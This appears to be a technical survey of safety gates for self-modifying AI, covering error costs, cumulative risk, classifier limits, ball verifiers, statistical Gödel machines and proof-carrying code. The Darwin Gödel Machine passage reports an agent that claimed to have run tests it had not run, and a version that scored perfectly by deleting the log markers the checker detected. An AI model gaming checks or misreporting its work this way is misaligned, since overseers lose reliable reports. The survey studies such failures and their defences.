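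Some systems can shut down when they fail, but an aircraft in flight cannot. Sha and colleagues call a system fail-safe if its failure causes no damage, and they include a separate safety controller for systems that are not. A self-modifying program that sorts photographs can shut down while its operators repair it, so H is little more than the lost service.

### Trying again after a rejection

A false rejection does less harm if the proposer can rework the change and submit it again. Althoubi makes this argument for gates that check an agent's actions. A refusal signals to the agent that the action did not happen, so it can try another, whereas a silent failure gives no signal. He built a tool that applies code edits and refuses when it cannot identify the right place. It silently misapplied one edit in 8,320 trials.

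But reworking takes time, and the harm H continues until a version passes. Some safe programs also have no proof acceptable to a given checker, so their proposers have to find a different program that does the same job. A sound verifier can allow unlimited attempts, but with an unsound one, each attempt is another chance of a false approval.

If acting wrongly is also easy to correct, a gate that avoids false rejections may be better. Althoubi's checker for shell commands blocks a command only when its syntax is invalid or the program it names does not exist. In his tests, these two checks never rejected a valid command, but they caught only half of the invalid ones. If an option looks wrong, the checker gives a warning but still lets the command run. This is reasonable when a bad command usually fails with an error message that the agent can read. Althoubi assumes that the agent is careless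 at worst, but a malicious agent could choose harmful commands that pass both checks.

### Having enough provable changes

If the earlier example's 1,000 proposals are all equally important, the test suite's 5 false approvals and 20 false rejections produce a total loss of 5C_A + 20C_R, and the sound verifier's 400 false rejections produce a loss of 400C_R. The sound verifier is better only if a false approval is more than 76 times as bad as a false rejection. If it is 10 times as bad, the test suite's loss is 70C_R and the sound verifier's is nearly six times as large.

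At ratios above 176, rejecting everything is also better than using the test suite. A high ratio can therefore justify banning self-modification, and a sound verifier is worth building only if it lets through enough useful changes to justify the work of proving them safe. Sha and colleagues describe what amounted to a ban at one factory. The line manager refused to install a process improvement that the research department had developed and demonstrated in a pilot plant, because the last attempt to modify the control code had stopped production and cost thousands of dollars. Sha and colleagues call such caution justifiable in critical systems but say it also undermines productivity and quality.

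Treating all proposals as equally important may make the sound verifier look better than it is. A major redesign is probably harder to prove safe than a small tweak, so the 400 rejected changes could contain most of the benefit. The harm from a false approval also varies from one change to another. In one of Elkan's examples, refusing a legitimate card payment costs the bank $20, refusing a fraudulent one gains it $20, approving a legitimate one earns 2%, and approving a fraudulent one loses the whole amount. The bank should approve a $50 payment if the chance of fraud is below 23%, but a $1,000 payment only if it is below 3.8%. A gate for self-modifications could likewise require proof for changes to critical components and accept tests for other changes, provided that those changes cannot affect the critical components.

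### Capping false approvals

Cost-based rules need a value for C_A, which is hard to estimate when the disaster has never happened. The Neyman-Pearson approach, which comes from hypothesis testing, instead caps the rate of the worse error and minimises the other. *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)* (Tong, Feng and Li, 2016) applies it to classifiers. For a gate, the cap α is the largest share of unsafe changes it may approve, and the aim is to reject as few safe changes as possible within that limit. *Imbalanced classification* (2020) notes that cost-sensitive learning provides no explicit guarantee that the worse error rate stays below a chosen level. Choosing α still involves judging how bad each error would be, but nobody has to put a number on it.

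A classifier can keep its observed error rate below the cap and still have a true error rate above it. In a simulation, Tong and colleagues set classifiers so that at most 5% of the examples they most wanted to catch got through in the sample data. Only about half of these classifiers had a true error rate below 5%. Their method uses examples held back from training to set a stricter threshold. It needs at least log δ / log(1 − α) of these examples, where α is the cap and δ is the acceptable chance of exceeding it. For a gate with α and δ both at 5%, that means 59 unsafe changes. The examples also have to be independent. Wang and Qi tested a language-model judge that made four false approvals, all on the same task. The upper limit on its false approval rate was 20% when they counted each run separately, but about 37% when they counted by task.

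A sound verifier requires α to be 0. The required number of examples grows without limit as α approaches 0, so no amount of testing can establish soundness. Tong and colleagues' method also assumes that future examples come from the same distribution as past ones, and a proposer searching for weaknesses would violate that assumption.

But soundness satisfies only the cap on false approvals. The Neyman-Pearson approach also requires minimizing false rejections, and for arbitrary programs, no sound verifier that always answers is the best one. Any such verifier rejects some safe changes, and approving one more of them gives a better verifier that is still sound.

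## How errors add up over many modifications

A threshold for one decision does not show how safe a system will be after thousands of them. Suppose that at each step the gate has a probability ε of approving an unsafe change, provided that it has not already done so. The probability that it gets through N steps without a false approval is:

(1 − ε)^N

If ε is 0.001, this is about 37% for 1,000 steps and about 0.005% for 10,000.

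Here ε is the risk per step, not the gate's error rate on unsafe changes. If a share u of proposals is unsafe and the gate approves a share δ of those, then ε = u × δ. In the earlier example, the test suite approved 5 of 100 unsafe changes, so δ was 5%, but only one proposal in ten was unsafe, so ε was 0.5%. Even at that rate, the chance of getting through 1,000 similar proposals without approving an unsafe change is less than 1%. A more careful proposer would lower ε without any change to the gate, and a hostile one that submitted only unsafe changes would raise it to 5% or more.

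If every step carries the same risk, however small, the chance of surviving all of them falls toward zero as the steps add up. If the risk shrinks fast enough, the chance of survival can level off above zero. For example, suppose the risk at step n is 1/(n+1)², which is 25% at the first step, 11% at the second and 6% at the third. The chance of surviving step n is then n(n+2)/(n+1)². When these fractions are multiplied, most factors cancel, and the chance of surviving N steps is (N+2)/(2(N+1)), which approaches 1/2 but never falls below it. A risk of 1/(n+1) shrinks too slowly, because the chance of surviving N steps is then 1/(N+1), which goes to zero. As long as no single step is certain to fail, long-run survival has a positive probability exactly when the risks add up to a finite total.

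### Separate risks and a shared doubt

In a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) argued for using formal proof when an AI modifies itself many times. He pointed to engineers who use machine-checked proofs to validate computer chips, which they cannot patch after manufacture. A machine can check a proof of ten billion steps as reliably as a proof of ten. He suggested that an AI that checked its own changes this way might keep its goals stable through a large number of them.

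The announcement of *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013), a draft by Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, argued that the total probability of catastrophe should not contain a significant independent contribution from each self-modification. Measuring average performance on test problems is therefore unsuitable for changes that could fail catastrophically, such as changes to the code that represents the system's goals. If a proof's axioms are true, its conclusion is too, so a thousandth proof from the same axioms adds no significant new risk.

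In the surrounding discussion, Yudkowsky spoke of a billion successive modifications. If each carries the same risk ε, a 99% chance of surviving them all requires ε to be no more than about one in 100 billion. Establishing this with the 95% confidence used earlier would take about 300 billion safe precedents, if they were the only evidence.

Another participant objected that risks of 1%, 0.1%, 0.01% and so on add up to less than 2%. That is correct, but a gate that applies the same tests to every change gives no reason to expect the risks to fall. Another objection was that later versions of the system would find and repair earlier mistakes. They might, but if the mistake is in the code that decides which changes are improvements, the system may fail to recognise it or may add more mistakes.

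A third objection was that the errors would not be independent, because the same flaw would cause many of them. This is the right way to think about a verifier that its designers believe to be sound. Let q be the probability that its design contains a flaw, and let ρ be the chance per step that a flaw, if there is one, leads to a false approval. The probability of surviving N steps is then:

1 − q + q(1 − ρ)^N

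If q is 1% and ρ is 0.001, the risk of at least one false approval is about 0.6% after 1,000 steps and 1% after 10,000, and it never exceeds 1%. A gate with an independent 0.001 risk of false approval at each step would almost certainly make at least one within 10,000 steps.

A proposer that searches for flaws can make ρ much larger, so designers should assume that if a flaw exists, the proposer will find it early. Researchers have found flaws in real verifiers, so q is not negligible. But searching cannot create flaws, so q limits the total risk as long as the verifier stays the same. The formula also applies to a test suite, but q is then close to 1 because almost any test suite will pass some unsafe program.

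### A limit on classifiers

Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, tries to turn the contrast between statistical gates and verifiers into a theorem. Let δ_n be the gate's probability of approving an unsafe change at step n, and let t_n be its probability of approving a safe one. Scrivens sets two conditions:

- The sum of all δ_n is finite. This keeps the chance of survival above zero whatever share of the proposals is unsafe, unless some δ_n is 1.
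- The sum of all t_n is infinite. This stops a gate from meeting the first condition by rejecting nearly everything.

The theorem assumes that if safe changes sometimes produce observations in a certain region, unsafe changes sometimes do too. The best gate approves changes whose observations are much more likely under a safe change than under an unsafe one. Observations with a very high ratio of these two likelihoods are rare, so tightening the gate to reduce δ_n also reduces t_n.

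Hölder's inequality, a standard result about integrals, makes this precise. Let R(x) be the ratio of the two probabilities for an observation x, and let A be the set of observations that the gate approves. Then t_n is the average of R(x) over unsafe changes, counting x only if it lies in A. The inequality splits this average into a constant C, which depends on how far the two distributions differ, and a power of δ_n:

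t_n ≤ C × δ_n^β, with β less than 1

For example, suppose the gate receives one measurement of each change, and the measurements of safe and unsafe changes follow two bell curves of equal width whose centres are one standard deviation apart. One valid choice is then C ≈ 2.7 and β = 2/3. If δ_n is 1/n², the bound on t_n is 2.7/n^(4/3). These bounds add up to about 9.8, so the gate would approve fewer than ten safe changes on average, however long it ran.

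The theorem covers only error rates that fall at least as fast as 1/n^p for some p greater than 1. Rates of 1/(n ln² n) fall more slowly but still have a finite sum, and Scrivens acknowledges that the best classifier may then meet both conditions, as it does in the bell-curve example. So overlap doesn't always make the two conditions incompatible, and the more useful result is a limit on what a classifier can do in a fixed number of steps.

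Suppose that the δ_n may add up to at most B over N steps. For the same bell curves, with centres Δ standard deviations apart, the sum of the t_n is at most:

N × Φ(Φ⁻¹(B/N) + Δ)

Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. With N = 10⁶, B = 1 and Δ = 1, the gate may approve one unsafe change in a million. The best classifier with that error rate approves 0.0087% of safe changes, or 87 in total. Scrivens compares this with about 500,000 approvals for a verifier.

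Both figures depend heavily on their assumptions. The 500,000 is a million steps multiplied by an acceptance rate of one half, which Scrivens obtains by choosing the size of the proposed changes. The classifier would reach 87 only if every proposal were safe, and would use its full risk budget only if every proposal were unsafe. If half the proposals were safe, it would approve about 44 of them, with a 61% chance of making no false approvals. The total also depends heavily on the separation Δ. Scrivens measured values between 0.059 and 0.091 in three simulated robots, and the formula gives a total below 2 for those values.

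The ceiling also assumes that the gate gets a fixed amount of evidence about each change. If it could take 23 independent, equally informative measurements, the combined separation would be √23, or about 4.8. The best classifier would then approve 52% of safe changes at the same error rate, slightly more than the verifier in Scrivens's comparison. Such measurements may be hard to get, since repeating a test on the same program adds nothing if the result never varies. An error rate of one in a million also depends on the exact shape of the distributions far from their centres. Yudkowsky made a similar point in the 2013 discussion, saying he would accept a tiny failure probability from statistical methods if their assumptions were true, but he doubted that they would be.

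### The ball verifier

Scrivens's example of a verifier starts from parameters θ₀ that have passed a full safety check. For a robot controller, the check simulates a fixed list of journeys and finds the margin m, the closest that the robot comes to any obstacle. Moving the parameters by a distance d moves the robot's path by at most L × d, where L is a Lipschitz constant. If d is less than m/L, the path moves by less than m and the robot cannot reach an obstacle. The verifier therefore approves new parameters exactly when they lie inside a ball of radius m/L around θ₀.

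In *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates*, Scrivens (2026) tested this on a 240-parameter controller that steers a simulated robot past three obstacles. The margin was 0.326 and the estimated L was 44.57, so the ball's radius was 0.0073. All 200 random changes drawn from inside the ball were safe. Checking a change took 0.01 milliseconds, compared with 410 milliseconds for the full simulation.

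Scrivens concludes that designers should build safety gates on verification rather than classification. But the ball verifier is also a yes/no rule, and the proof of his theorem applies to any such rule, however the designers arrived at it. The verifier escapes the theorem only because safe changes can fall inside the ball but unsafe ones cannot, which makes the overlap assumption false. The assumption is then false for every gate that takes the same parameters as input, and a neural network that learned the same ball would also make no false approvals.

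The theorem's classifiers take as input a short summary of each change, and safe and unsafe changes may well overlap in that summary, whereas the ball verifier checks every parameter. Scrivens lists systems restricted to a "pre-verified subspace" among the cases where his results may not apply, and the ball is a region of that kind. Unlike the designers of a classifier, the ball verifier's designers have an argument that everything it approves is safe, and this is its real advantage.

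Some of the classifiers in the experiments also received all 240 parameters as input. One was a deep network that classified every training example correctly, yet its values of δ_n added up to 52 over 200 steps. This is good evidence that training accuracy is a poor guide to safety. However, the theorem does not apply here, because a ball of safe changes exists in that space and the overlap assumption is false.

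The two kinds of gate were also tested on changes of very different sizes. The random changes to the 240-parameter controller had a standard deviation of 0.01 per parameter in the classifier tests and 0.00033, about thirty times smaller, in the ball verifier's test. According to Scrivens, the ball verifier accepts fewer than one in a million changes of the larger size, so over a million steps it would approve fewer than one on average, no better than the ceiling for a classifier. A sound verifier avoids cumulative risk here by accepting only very small changes.

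### Whether approvals amount to improvement

In another test, the ball verifier approved all 500 random changes. At that rate, the sum of the t_n grows without limit, so Scrivens's second condition holds. But t_n measures how often the gate approves safe changes, whether or not they are improvements. Every approved version lies within the same small distance of θ₀, so a system could keep getting approvals forever by moving back and forth inside the ball. When Scrivens searched for improvements within a single ball, the controller's score rose by about 3%, and the search ended at 95% of the radius, the limit he had set.

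To go further, the system has to chain balls together. It runs the full safety check on its new parameters, measures the new margin, estimates a new L and draws a new ball. Ten balls improved the 240-parameter controller by about 10%, while its margin fell from 0.357 to 0.050 in the run that Scrivens tabulates. With a simulated two-jointed arm, the margin grew as the arm improved, so later balls were larger. When Scrivens added obstacles to the arm's workspace, the margin shrank from 0.046 to 0.001 and the radius from 0.084 to 0.005, and the reward stopped improving after about the sixth ball. Chaining can therefore extend improvement beyond one ball, but it can stall when the best behaviour is close to the limit of what is safe.

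In one of five repetitions with obstacles, the gate made 6 false approvals in 400 checks. Scrivens had estimated L by sampling changes and multiplying the steepest response by 2.5, but the true value was most likely even higher, which would explain the errors. Each new ball needs a new estimate with its own chance of error, so a chain of estimated balls brings back the cumulative risk that the verifier was supposed to remove.

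A proven value of L avoids this problem but makes the balls much smaller. Scrivens derived such values for controllers with up to 17,408 parameters. For the largest controller, the proven radius was about 0.00003, compared with an estimated radius of 0.024.

### What the language-model tests establish

Scrivens also applied the ball verifier to GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters. He fine-tuned it with LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters (here 147,456). He measured safety by perplexity, a score that is higher when a model predicts text less well. The fine-tuned model scored 16.3, and he counted any version below 32.6 as safe. All 50 random changes from inside the ball were safe, while 8 of 100 from outside it were not.

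Fifty successes in 50 trials are compatible with a failure rate of almost 6%, so the guarantee depends on the estimate of L. Scrivens estimated L by sampling 100 random directions and multiplying the result by five. The steepest response in a sample is only a lower bound on L. In a space of 147,456 dimensions, 100 directions cover very little, and a proposer that optimises may find steep directions that random sampling would miss.

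Scrivens capped the reported radius at half the size of the original parameters, which gave 2.53. The formula gives a radius of about 97, which is the margin of 16.31 divided by the estimated L of 0.168. The 8 unsafe changes all lay more than 3.8 from the centre. If any of them lay within 97, the uncapped ball would have included an unsafe change, and the estimated L was too small at that distance.

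Even a proven value of L would show only that perplexity stays below the threshold. A model can predict ordinary text well and still give dangerous instructions, so this policy covers little of what people usually mean by a safe language model.

In a larger test, Scrivens fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7.6 billion parameters. The ball verifier approved 158 of 200 training steps, and the other 42 went to a full check of ten adversarial prompts, which the model passed every time. When Scrivens repeated the run with 50 prompts, the ball verifier approved 151 steps, the model failed 20 of 49 full checks, and the final model did not meet the safety standard. He presents the similar approval rates as evidence that the method works with any safety check. The similar rates also show that the ball verifier's approval rate is a poor indicator of whether the model is safe.

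### Spending an error budget

An operator can also allow some errors and limit their total probability. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, first posted October 2025, substantially revised 2026) does this for a policy that requires each change to improve the system. It replaces the original Gödel machine's proof of improvement with a statistical test.

The operator chooses a limit, such as 5%, on the chance of ever adopting a change that is not an improvement. Attempt number k is then allowed a chance of error of at most 0.05/(k(k+1)), which is 2.5% for the first attempt, 0.83% for the second and 0.42% for the third. These allowances never add up to more than 5%, however many attempts there are. The chance of at least one error is never more than the sum of the separate chances, so the 5% limit holds even if the errors are not independent.

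One test works like a series of bets. A gambler starts with $1 and repeatedly bets a fixed share of the money that the new version will score higher than the current one in a fresh comparison. If the new version is no better, the bets bring no profit on average, and the chance of ever reaching $40 is at most 1 in 40, or 2.5%. The gate adopts the first candidate only if the gambler reaches $40. The operator can check the gambler's money after every comparison and stop at any time, which would invalidate many ordinary tests.

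Later attempts have smaller error allowances and need more evidence, but the amount needed grows slowly. Suppose a candidate scores one percentage point higher than the current version, and the operator wants a 90% chance of adopting it. Based on a formula that Wu and colleagues give for a simpler test, about 240,000 comparisons are enough at the first attempt and about 630,000 at the thousandth. They also prove that if the evidence from each attempt is capped at a fixed strength, the expected number of adoptions is finite even over an endless run. The limit on Scrivens's classifiers arises similarly, because each change provides only a fixed amount of evidence. A statistical gate can keep approving changes if it can keep gathering stronger evidence about them.

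Requiring a real improvement also prevents small losses from gradually adding up. Wu and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Feng, Emerson and Simon that examined this problem, called "bio-creep", in updates to medical software. If a regulator accepts any update that is not much worse than the previous version, a long series of updates can produce a large decline. Twenty updates that each lower accuracy by half a percentage point would lower it by ten points in total.

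The experiments give limited support for budgeting errors over the whole run. In one, the system chose settings for a numerical integration program over 2,000 runs of 40 rounds each. A gate that relied on eight quick comparisons adopted at least one non-improvement in 76.5% of the runs, while the budgeted gate never did. The budgeted gate also reached a slightly higher final success rate, 77.7% against 75.8%, but it used about nine times as many comparisons. But a gate that gave every attempt the same 5% error allowance also adopted no non-improvements, and it reached almost the same final result with slightly fewer comparisons than the budgeted gate.

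On artificial problems, the budgeted gate made an error in at most 0.2% of runs, compared with 3.4% to 4% for the gate with a fixed allowance. Nearly all of the difference came from changes that had no effect, and both gates adopted harmful changes extremely rarely. The budgeted gate also missed more real improvements. Its advantage is a guarantee that holds for runs of any length, which 40-round experiments can hardly show.

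Wu and colleagues also trained an image classifier in two rounds. In the first, the best candidate was 11.9 percentage points more accurate than the existing model on 25,000 test draws, and the gate adopted it. In the second, a candidate that had looked 0.4 points better during development showed no gain on fresh draws, and the gate kept the existing model. The experiment shows that the procedure can run from start to finish, but two decisions provide almost no evidence about error rates over a long sequence. Wu and colleagues no longer count several learning experiments from their earlier work as certified improvements, because the available evidence does not show that those changes passed a valid test.

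The budget limits how often errors occur, but not how much damage they do. A 5% chance of ever making a bad change may be acceptable if the change only adds a useless setting, but probably not if it disables the system's safeguards. The guarantee also requires fresh evidence from the distribution on which the operator wants the system to perform well. If a candidate behaves well on that distribution and badly elsewhere, a larger sample will only make the gate more likely to approve it.

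### Self-modification without a budget

The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu, Cong Lu, Robert Lange and Jeff Clune introduced in 2025, drops proof and has no overall error budget. It is a language-model coding agent that rewrites its own tools and instructions. The system tests each new version on programming tasks and stores it in an archive if it still works and can still edit code. A version does not have to beat its parent, because a worse one may lead to a better one later. The archive keeps earlier versions, so a bad change doesn't destroy the good ones. The agent's score rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software repairs, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a set of coding exercises in several languages.

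The developers also reported that the agent sometimes claimed to have run tests that it had not run. They set it the task of fixing this and scored new versions with a program that looked for certain markers in the logs. One version got a perfect score by removing the markers, which left the program with nothing to detect. Running the scoring program again would not have exposed the fault, because every run would have returned the same perfect score.

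## Proof-carrying code: the proposer supplies the proof

Proof-carrying code is a scheme for safely running programs from untrusted sources. Whoever supplies a program must attach a formal proof that it satisfies a published policy, and the computer that receives it (the host) checks the proof before running the program. Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, proposed the scheme for code that users want to add to an operating system's kernel. In a self-modifying system, the program would be the proposed change and the host would be the system about to install it. Because the proof covers every run, the host doesn't need to test the program on a sample of cases.

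### The protocol

The host's policy has three main parts. The precondition states what the host guarantees when it starts the program, such as which register contains the address of the data. The verification-condition generator turns machine code into a logical formula, the verification condition, which is true only if the code is safe. The third part is a set of rules for proving such formulas. The host can also add a postcondition, which must be true when the program finishes.

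The exchange then has five steps:

1. The host publishes the policy.
2. The proposer compiles a program to machine code and runs the generator on it to obtain the formula.
3. The proposer finds a proof of the formula and sends it with the machine code.
4. The host runs its own copy of the generator on the code it received and checks that the proof establishes the resulting formula.
5. If the check succeeds, the host runs the code directly on its processor, as many times as it needs to, without run-time checks.

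The host has to compute the formula itself in step 4. If it accepted the proposer's version, a hostile proposer could send dangerous code with a valid proof of something trivial, such as 1 = 1.

To connect the formula with safety, Necula and Lee describe the processor as an abstract machine that gets stuck whenever a program attempts a read or write that the policy forbids. They prove that if a program's formula has a proof, and the program starts in a state that satisfies the precondition, the abstract machine never gets stuck. It either reaches a return instruction with the postcondition satisfied or can take another step. A real processor doesn't make the abstract machine's checks, but it behaves the same way on a program that would pass them all.

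### A worked example

Necula and Lee tested the scheme on packet filters, small programs that examine each incoming network packet and decide whether an application should receive it. Under their policy, a filter may read the packet and a 16-byte scratch area, but may write only to the scratch area. It must leave certain registers alone, and it may jump only forward, so it always finishes.

Suppose a filter needs the 8-byte word that starts 64 bytes into the packet. Ethernet packets are at least 64 bytes long, and a packet of exactly 64 bytes ends just before that word, so the filter has to check the length first. The host puts the packet's address in register r1 and its length in r2, and the filter leaves its answer in r0. Let rd(a) mean that the program may read the word at address a. Leaving out the conditions that keep values within 64 bits, the relevant part of the precondition is:

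for every i, if 0 ≤ i < r2 and i is a multiple of 8, then rd(r1 + i)

The filter has four instructions. The last column shows what must be true just before each one, with ⇒ meaning "implies".

| Line | Instruction | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | set r0 to 0 | r2 > 64 ⇒ rd(r1 + 64) |
| 2 | if r2 ≤ 64, jump to line 4 | r2 > 64 ⇒ rd(r1 + 64) |
| 3 | load r0 from address r1 + 64 | rd(r1 + 64) |
| 4 | return | true |

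The generator fills in this column from the bottom. The policy has no postcondition here, so the return on line 4 requires nothing. The load on line 3 requires permission to read its address. The branch on line 2 leads to line 3 only if r2 is greater than 64, so the generator makes line 3's condition depend on that. For an assignment, it takes the next line's condition and substitutes the new value for the register. Line 1 changes only r0, which the condition doesn't mention. The verification condition for the whole program is therefore:

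for all values of the registers and memory, precondition ⇒ (r2 > 64 ⇒ rd(r1 + 64))

The proposer can prove it like this:

1. Assume the precondition, and assume that r2 > 64.
2. By arithmetic, 64 is at least 0 and is a multiple of 8.
3. By the second assumption, 64 < r2.
4. The precondition covers every i, including 64. So if 0 ≤ 64 < r2 and 64 is a multiple of 8, then rd(r1 + 64).
5. Steps 2 and 3 meet those requirements, so rd(r1 + 64).
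6. Step 5 depends on the assumption that r2 > 64, so the precondition alone gives r2 > 64 ⇒ rd(r1 + 64).
7. Nothing in the argument depends on particular values of the registers or memory, so the result holds for all of them.

On a 65-byte packet, seven of the eight bytes the filter reads lie beyond the end of the packet. The precondition allows this, so the host must make sure those bytes are harmless.

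If a compiler split line 3 into two instructions, first putting r1 + 64 in register r4 and then loading from r4, the substitution would produce the same formula. Necula and Lee expected the choice of registers and the order of instructions to have no effect on the formula in general, so proposers can optimise their code by hand. The arithmetic rules need care because a 64-bit register wraps round to 0 after its largest value. Even simplifying a + b − b to a requires a proof that a is a valid register value.

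### Changing one instruction

Suppose that someone alters one instruction after the proposer has attached the proof.

If line 3 loads from r1 + 72 instead, the host's generator produces r2 > 64 ⇒ rd(r1 + 72). The attached proof doesn't establish this, so the host rejects the program. The rejection is correct, and a new proof would not help, because the precondition doesn't allow a read at offset 72 in a 65-byte packet.

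If line 3 loads from r1 + 56, the program is safe, but the host falsely rejects the program because the proof is still about offset 64. The proposer can correct this by proving the new formula, which takes the same steps with 56 in place of 64.

If line 1 sets r0 to 1 instead of 0, the formula stays the same and the old proof is still valid, so the host accepts the altered filter. The filter still reads only what the policy allows. It now returns a different answer for 64-byte packets, but the policy doesn't cover what the filter returns.

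An attacker could also replace both the code and the proof, but the new proof would have to prove the new code's formula. Necula and Lee call proof-carrying code tamper-proof because the host either detects an alteration or runs code that still satisfies the policy. A host that needs the original program, not just a safe one, must separately check that the code is the original.

### Proof checking as type checking

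In a typed programming language, every expression has a type, such as "number" or "function from numbers to text", and a type checker rejects any program that gives a function the wrong type of argument. Necula and Lee encode proofs in the Edinburgh Logical Framework (LF), a small typed language that Harper, Honsell and Plotkin (1993) introduced in *A Framework for Defining Logics*. Each formula F has a corresponding type pf F, and any expression of that type represents a proof of F.

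Each proof rule becomes a typed function. For the rule that A and B together give A ∧ B ("A and B"), there is a function andi. It takes a proof of A and a proof of B, and returns a proof of A ∧ B. To prove that A ⇒ B, the function impi takes another function, one that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. Necula (1997), in *Proof-Carrying Code*, explains this encoding in detail, and his later textbook chapter of the same name illustrates it with the formula F ⇒ (F ∧ F). In shortened notation, the proof is:

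impi (x ↦ andi x x)

Here x is an assumed proof of F, so it has type pf F. The expression andi x x then has type pf (F ∧ F), and the whole expression has type pf (F ⇒ (F ∧ F)). If a forger offered the same expression as a proof of F ⇒ (F ∧ G), the checker would reject it because the second x would need type pf G but has type pf F. The variable x also exists only inside the parentheses, which prevents a proof from relying on an assumption outside the part where it applies. In the packet example, r2 > 64 is an assumption of this kind.

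The same checker works for many logics because the host supplies the rules and their types as a separate list. Necula used one checker for both packet filters and extensions to the run-time system of the programming language ML, changing only the list. The 1996 version of the checker was about five pages of C.

Checking a proof takes little computation because each step includes the rule to use and what to apply it to. The checker goes through the proof once and never searches. Finding the proof means making those choices, such as taking i to be 64 in the example. For first-order logic in general, no algorithm can always determine whether a proof exists.

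Necula and Lee's theorem prover, which they called "admittedly a toy", took 5 to 10 seconds to prove a packet filter safe without help. Checking the proof took 1 to 3 milliseconds, thousands of times less. The prover sometimes got stuck until a programmer added a fact about arithmetic as an axiom, such as that any number greater than 0 is at least 0. The host has to accept each added axiom too, and a false one could let unsafe code be proved safe.

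### Loops and large proofs

For a program with a loop, the proposer must also supply a loop invariant, a statement that is true every time execution reaches the start of the loop. Without it, the generator would have to follow the loop round by round, which it can't do if the number of rounds is unknown.

Suppose the policy allows loops, and a program adds up all the words in a packet. It keeps its current offset in r4, starting at 0. In each round it loads the word at r1 + r4, adds 8 to r4, and repeats if r4 < r2. A suitable invariant is that r4 is a multiple of 8 and 0 ≤ r4 < r2. The proposer then has to prove that:

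- the invariant is true at the start, which follows because r4 is 0 and every packet is at least 64 bytes long;
- the invariant makes the load safe, which follows from the precondition;
- the invariant is true again whenever the loop repeats, which follows because adding 8 to a multiple of 8 gives another one, and the loop repeats only if r4 < r2.

The host doesn't have to trust the invariant. If the proposer claims that r4 is always 0, the third proof fails. If the proposer claims only that 0 ≤ r4 < r2, the invariant is true but too weak to show that the load is safe, because it doesn't require r4 to be a multiple of 8. The host then rejects the program even though it is safe.

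Necula and Lee tried proof-carrying code with a routine that computes the checksum of a packet header. The routine has 39 instructions, 8 of them in the main loop, and runs twice as fast as the standard version in the kernel. The code and proof together took 1,610 bytes, and checking took 3.6 milliseconds. But they had to write the loop invariants by hand, which they considered the main obstacle to generating proofs automatically.

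Necula thought it unlikely that proving programs safe after they were written would scale to realistic sizes, and more promising to have compilers produce the proof as they translate the program. When the source language guarantees memory safety through its types, the invariants mostly state the type of value in each register, information the compiler already has. Necula's textbook chapter reports that a simple prover could automatically build proofs for all of Java's type-safety policy. This method covers only what the source language guarantees, so a policy that forbids a scheduler to starve any task would still need invariants from another source.

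Proofs can also become very large. Each branch splits the program into two paths, so 20 branches in a row can produce about a million paths, and in the worst case the proof has to cover each one separately. Extra invariants between the branches can prevent this by dividing the proof into smaller parts. The LF encoding makes proofs larger still because it repeats formulas. Written out in full, the short proof of F ⇒ (F ∧ F) contains six copies of F. *Efficient Representation and Validation of Proofs* (Necula and Lee, 1998) describes a format that leaves out most of these copies, which the checker reconstructs as it goes. This reduced some proofs from several megabytes to tens of kilobytes.

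### The packet-filter experiment

Necula and Lee wrote four typical filters in hand-tuned assembly language for the DEC Alpha processor. IP, ARP and TCP in the table are standard network protocols.

| Filter | Packets accepted | Instructions | Code and proof (bytes) | Checking time (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All IP packets | 8 | 385 | 0.78 |
| 2 | IP packets from a given network | 15 | 516 | 1.07 |
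| 3 | IP or ARP packets between two given networks | 47 | 1,024 | 2.35 |
| 4 | TCP packets to a given port | 28 | 814 | 1.71 |

An Alpha instruction takes four bytes, so the code makes up only 8% to 18% of each file. Nearly all the rest is the proof and a table for decoding it.

The researchers ran the filters on a recording of 200,000 packets from a busy network at Carnegie Mellon University and compared them with three alternatives:

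- The BSD Packet Filter interprets each filter and checks its memory accesses as it runs. Its filters were about ten times slower.
- Software fault isolation inserts extra instructions that keep memory accesses within a permitted region. The filters with proofs ran about 25% faster.
- Modula-3 is a programming language whose safe subset prevents invalid memory accesses. Necula puts the filters with proofs at twice the speed of the Modula-3 versions.

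The proof is checked once, before the first packet. For filter 4, the time saved made up for the checking time after 1,200 packets compared with the BSD filter, 10,500 compared with Modula-3, and 28,000 compared with fault isolation. The network carried about 1,000 packets per second, so even 28,000 packets took less than half a minute.

Much of the tenfold gap probably comes from comparing an interpreter with hand-tuned machine code. Necula and Lee acknowledge that a host could compile such filters instead, though they would take longer to start. The comparison with fault isolation better shows how much run-time checks slow a filter, because the researchers added the checks to the same assembly code. The two policies still differed slightly, since the fault-isolated filters could read anywhere in a 2,048-byte block around the packet. The programmers could not tell the Modula-3 compiler that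 every packet is at least 64 bytes long, so it kept some checks that a proof could have shown to be unnecessary.

The experiment shows that checking proofs can be fast enough for practical use. It provides little evidence about false rejections, because the researchers wrote all four filters themselves, none of them contained a loop, and the prover had help when it got stuck. Other proposers might fail to find proofs for many safe programs.

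### What happens to the two errors

The host's protection against false approvals doesn't depend on who wrote the code or the proof. A false approval requires a fault in something the host relies on, such as the generator, the proof rules or the checker. However many bugs the proposer's compiler and theorem prover have, the worst outcome is a proof that the host rejects.

The host therefore needs no cryptography to establish that a program is safe. A digital signature shows who approved a program, but people can sign unsafe programs. Necula and Lee thought signatures would probably be faster to check and much faster to produce than proofs. In a self-modifying system, though, a signature from the current version would show only that this version had approved its successor, possibly by mistake.

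With proof-carrying code, avoiding false rejections becomes mainly the proposer's responsibility. The range analysis described earlier rejected a safe read of table entry x + y because it didn't record that y was 63 − x. A verification-condition generator would substitute 63 − x for y, and the proposer could then prove that x + (63 − x) is 63. The host could approve the program without a more sophisticated analysis of its own.

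When the proposer supplies the proof, the acceptance rate depends on the proposer as well as the verifier. A better theorem prover can get more safe changes approved without any change to the host's checker, so it adds no new way for an unsafe change to pass. If the host relies on its own analysis instead, accepting more programs usually requires a more complicated analysis, with more places for bugs.

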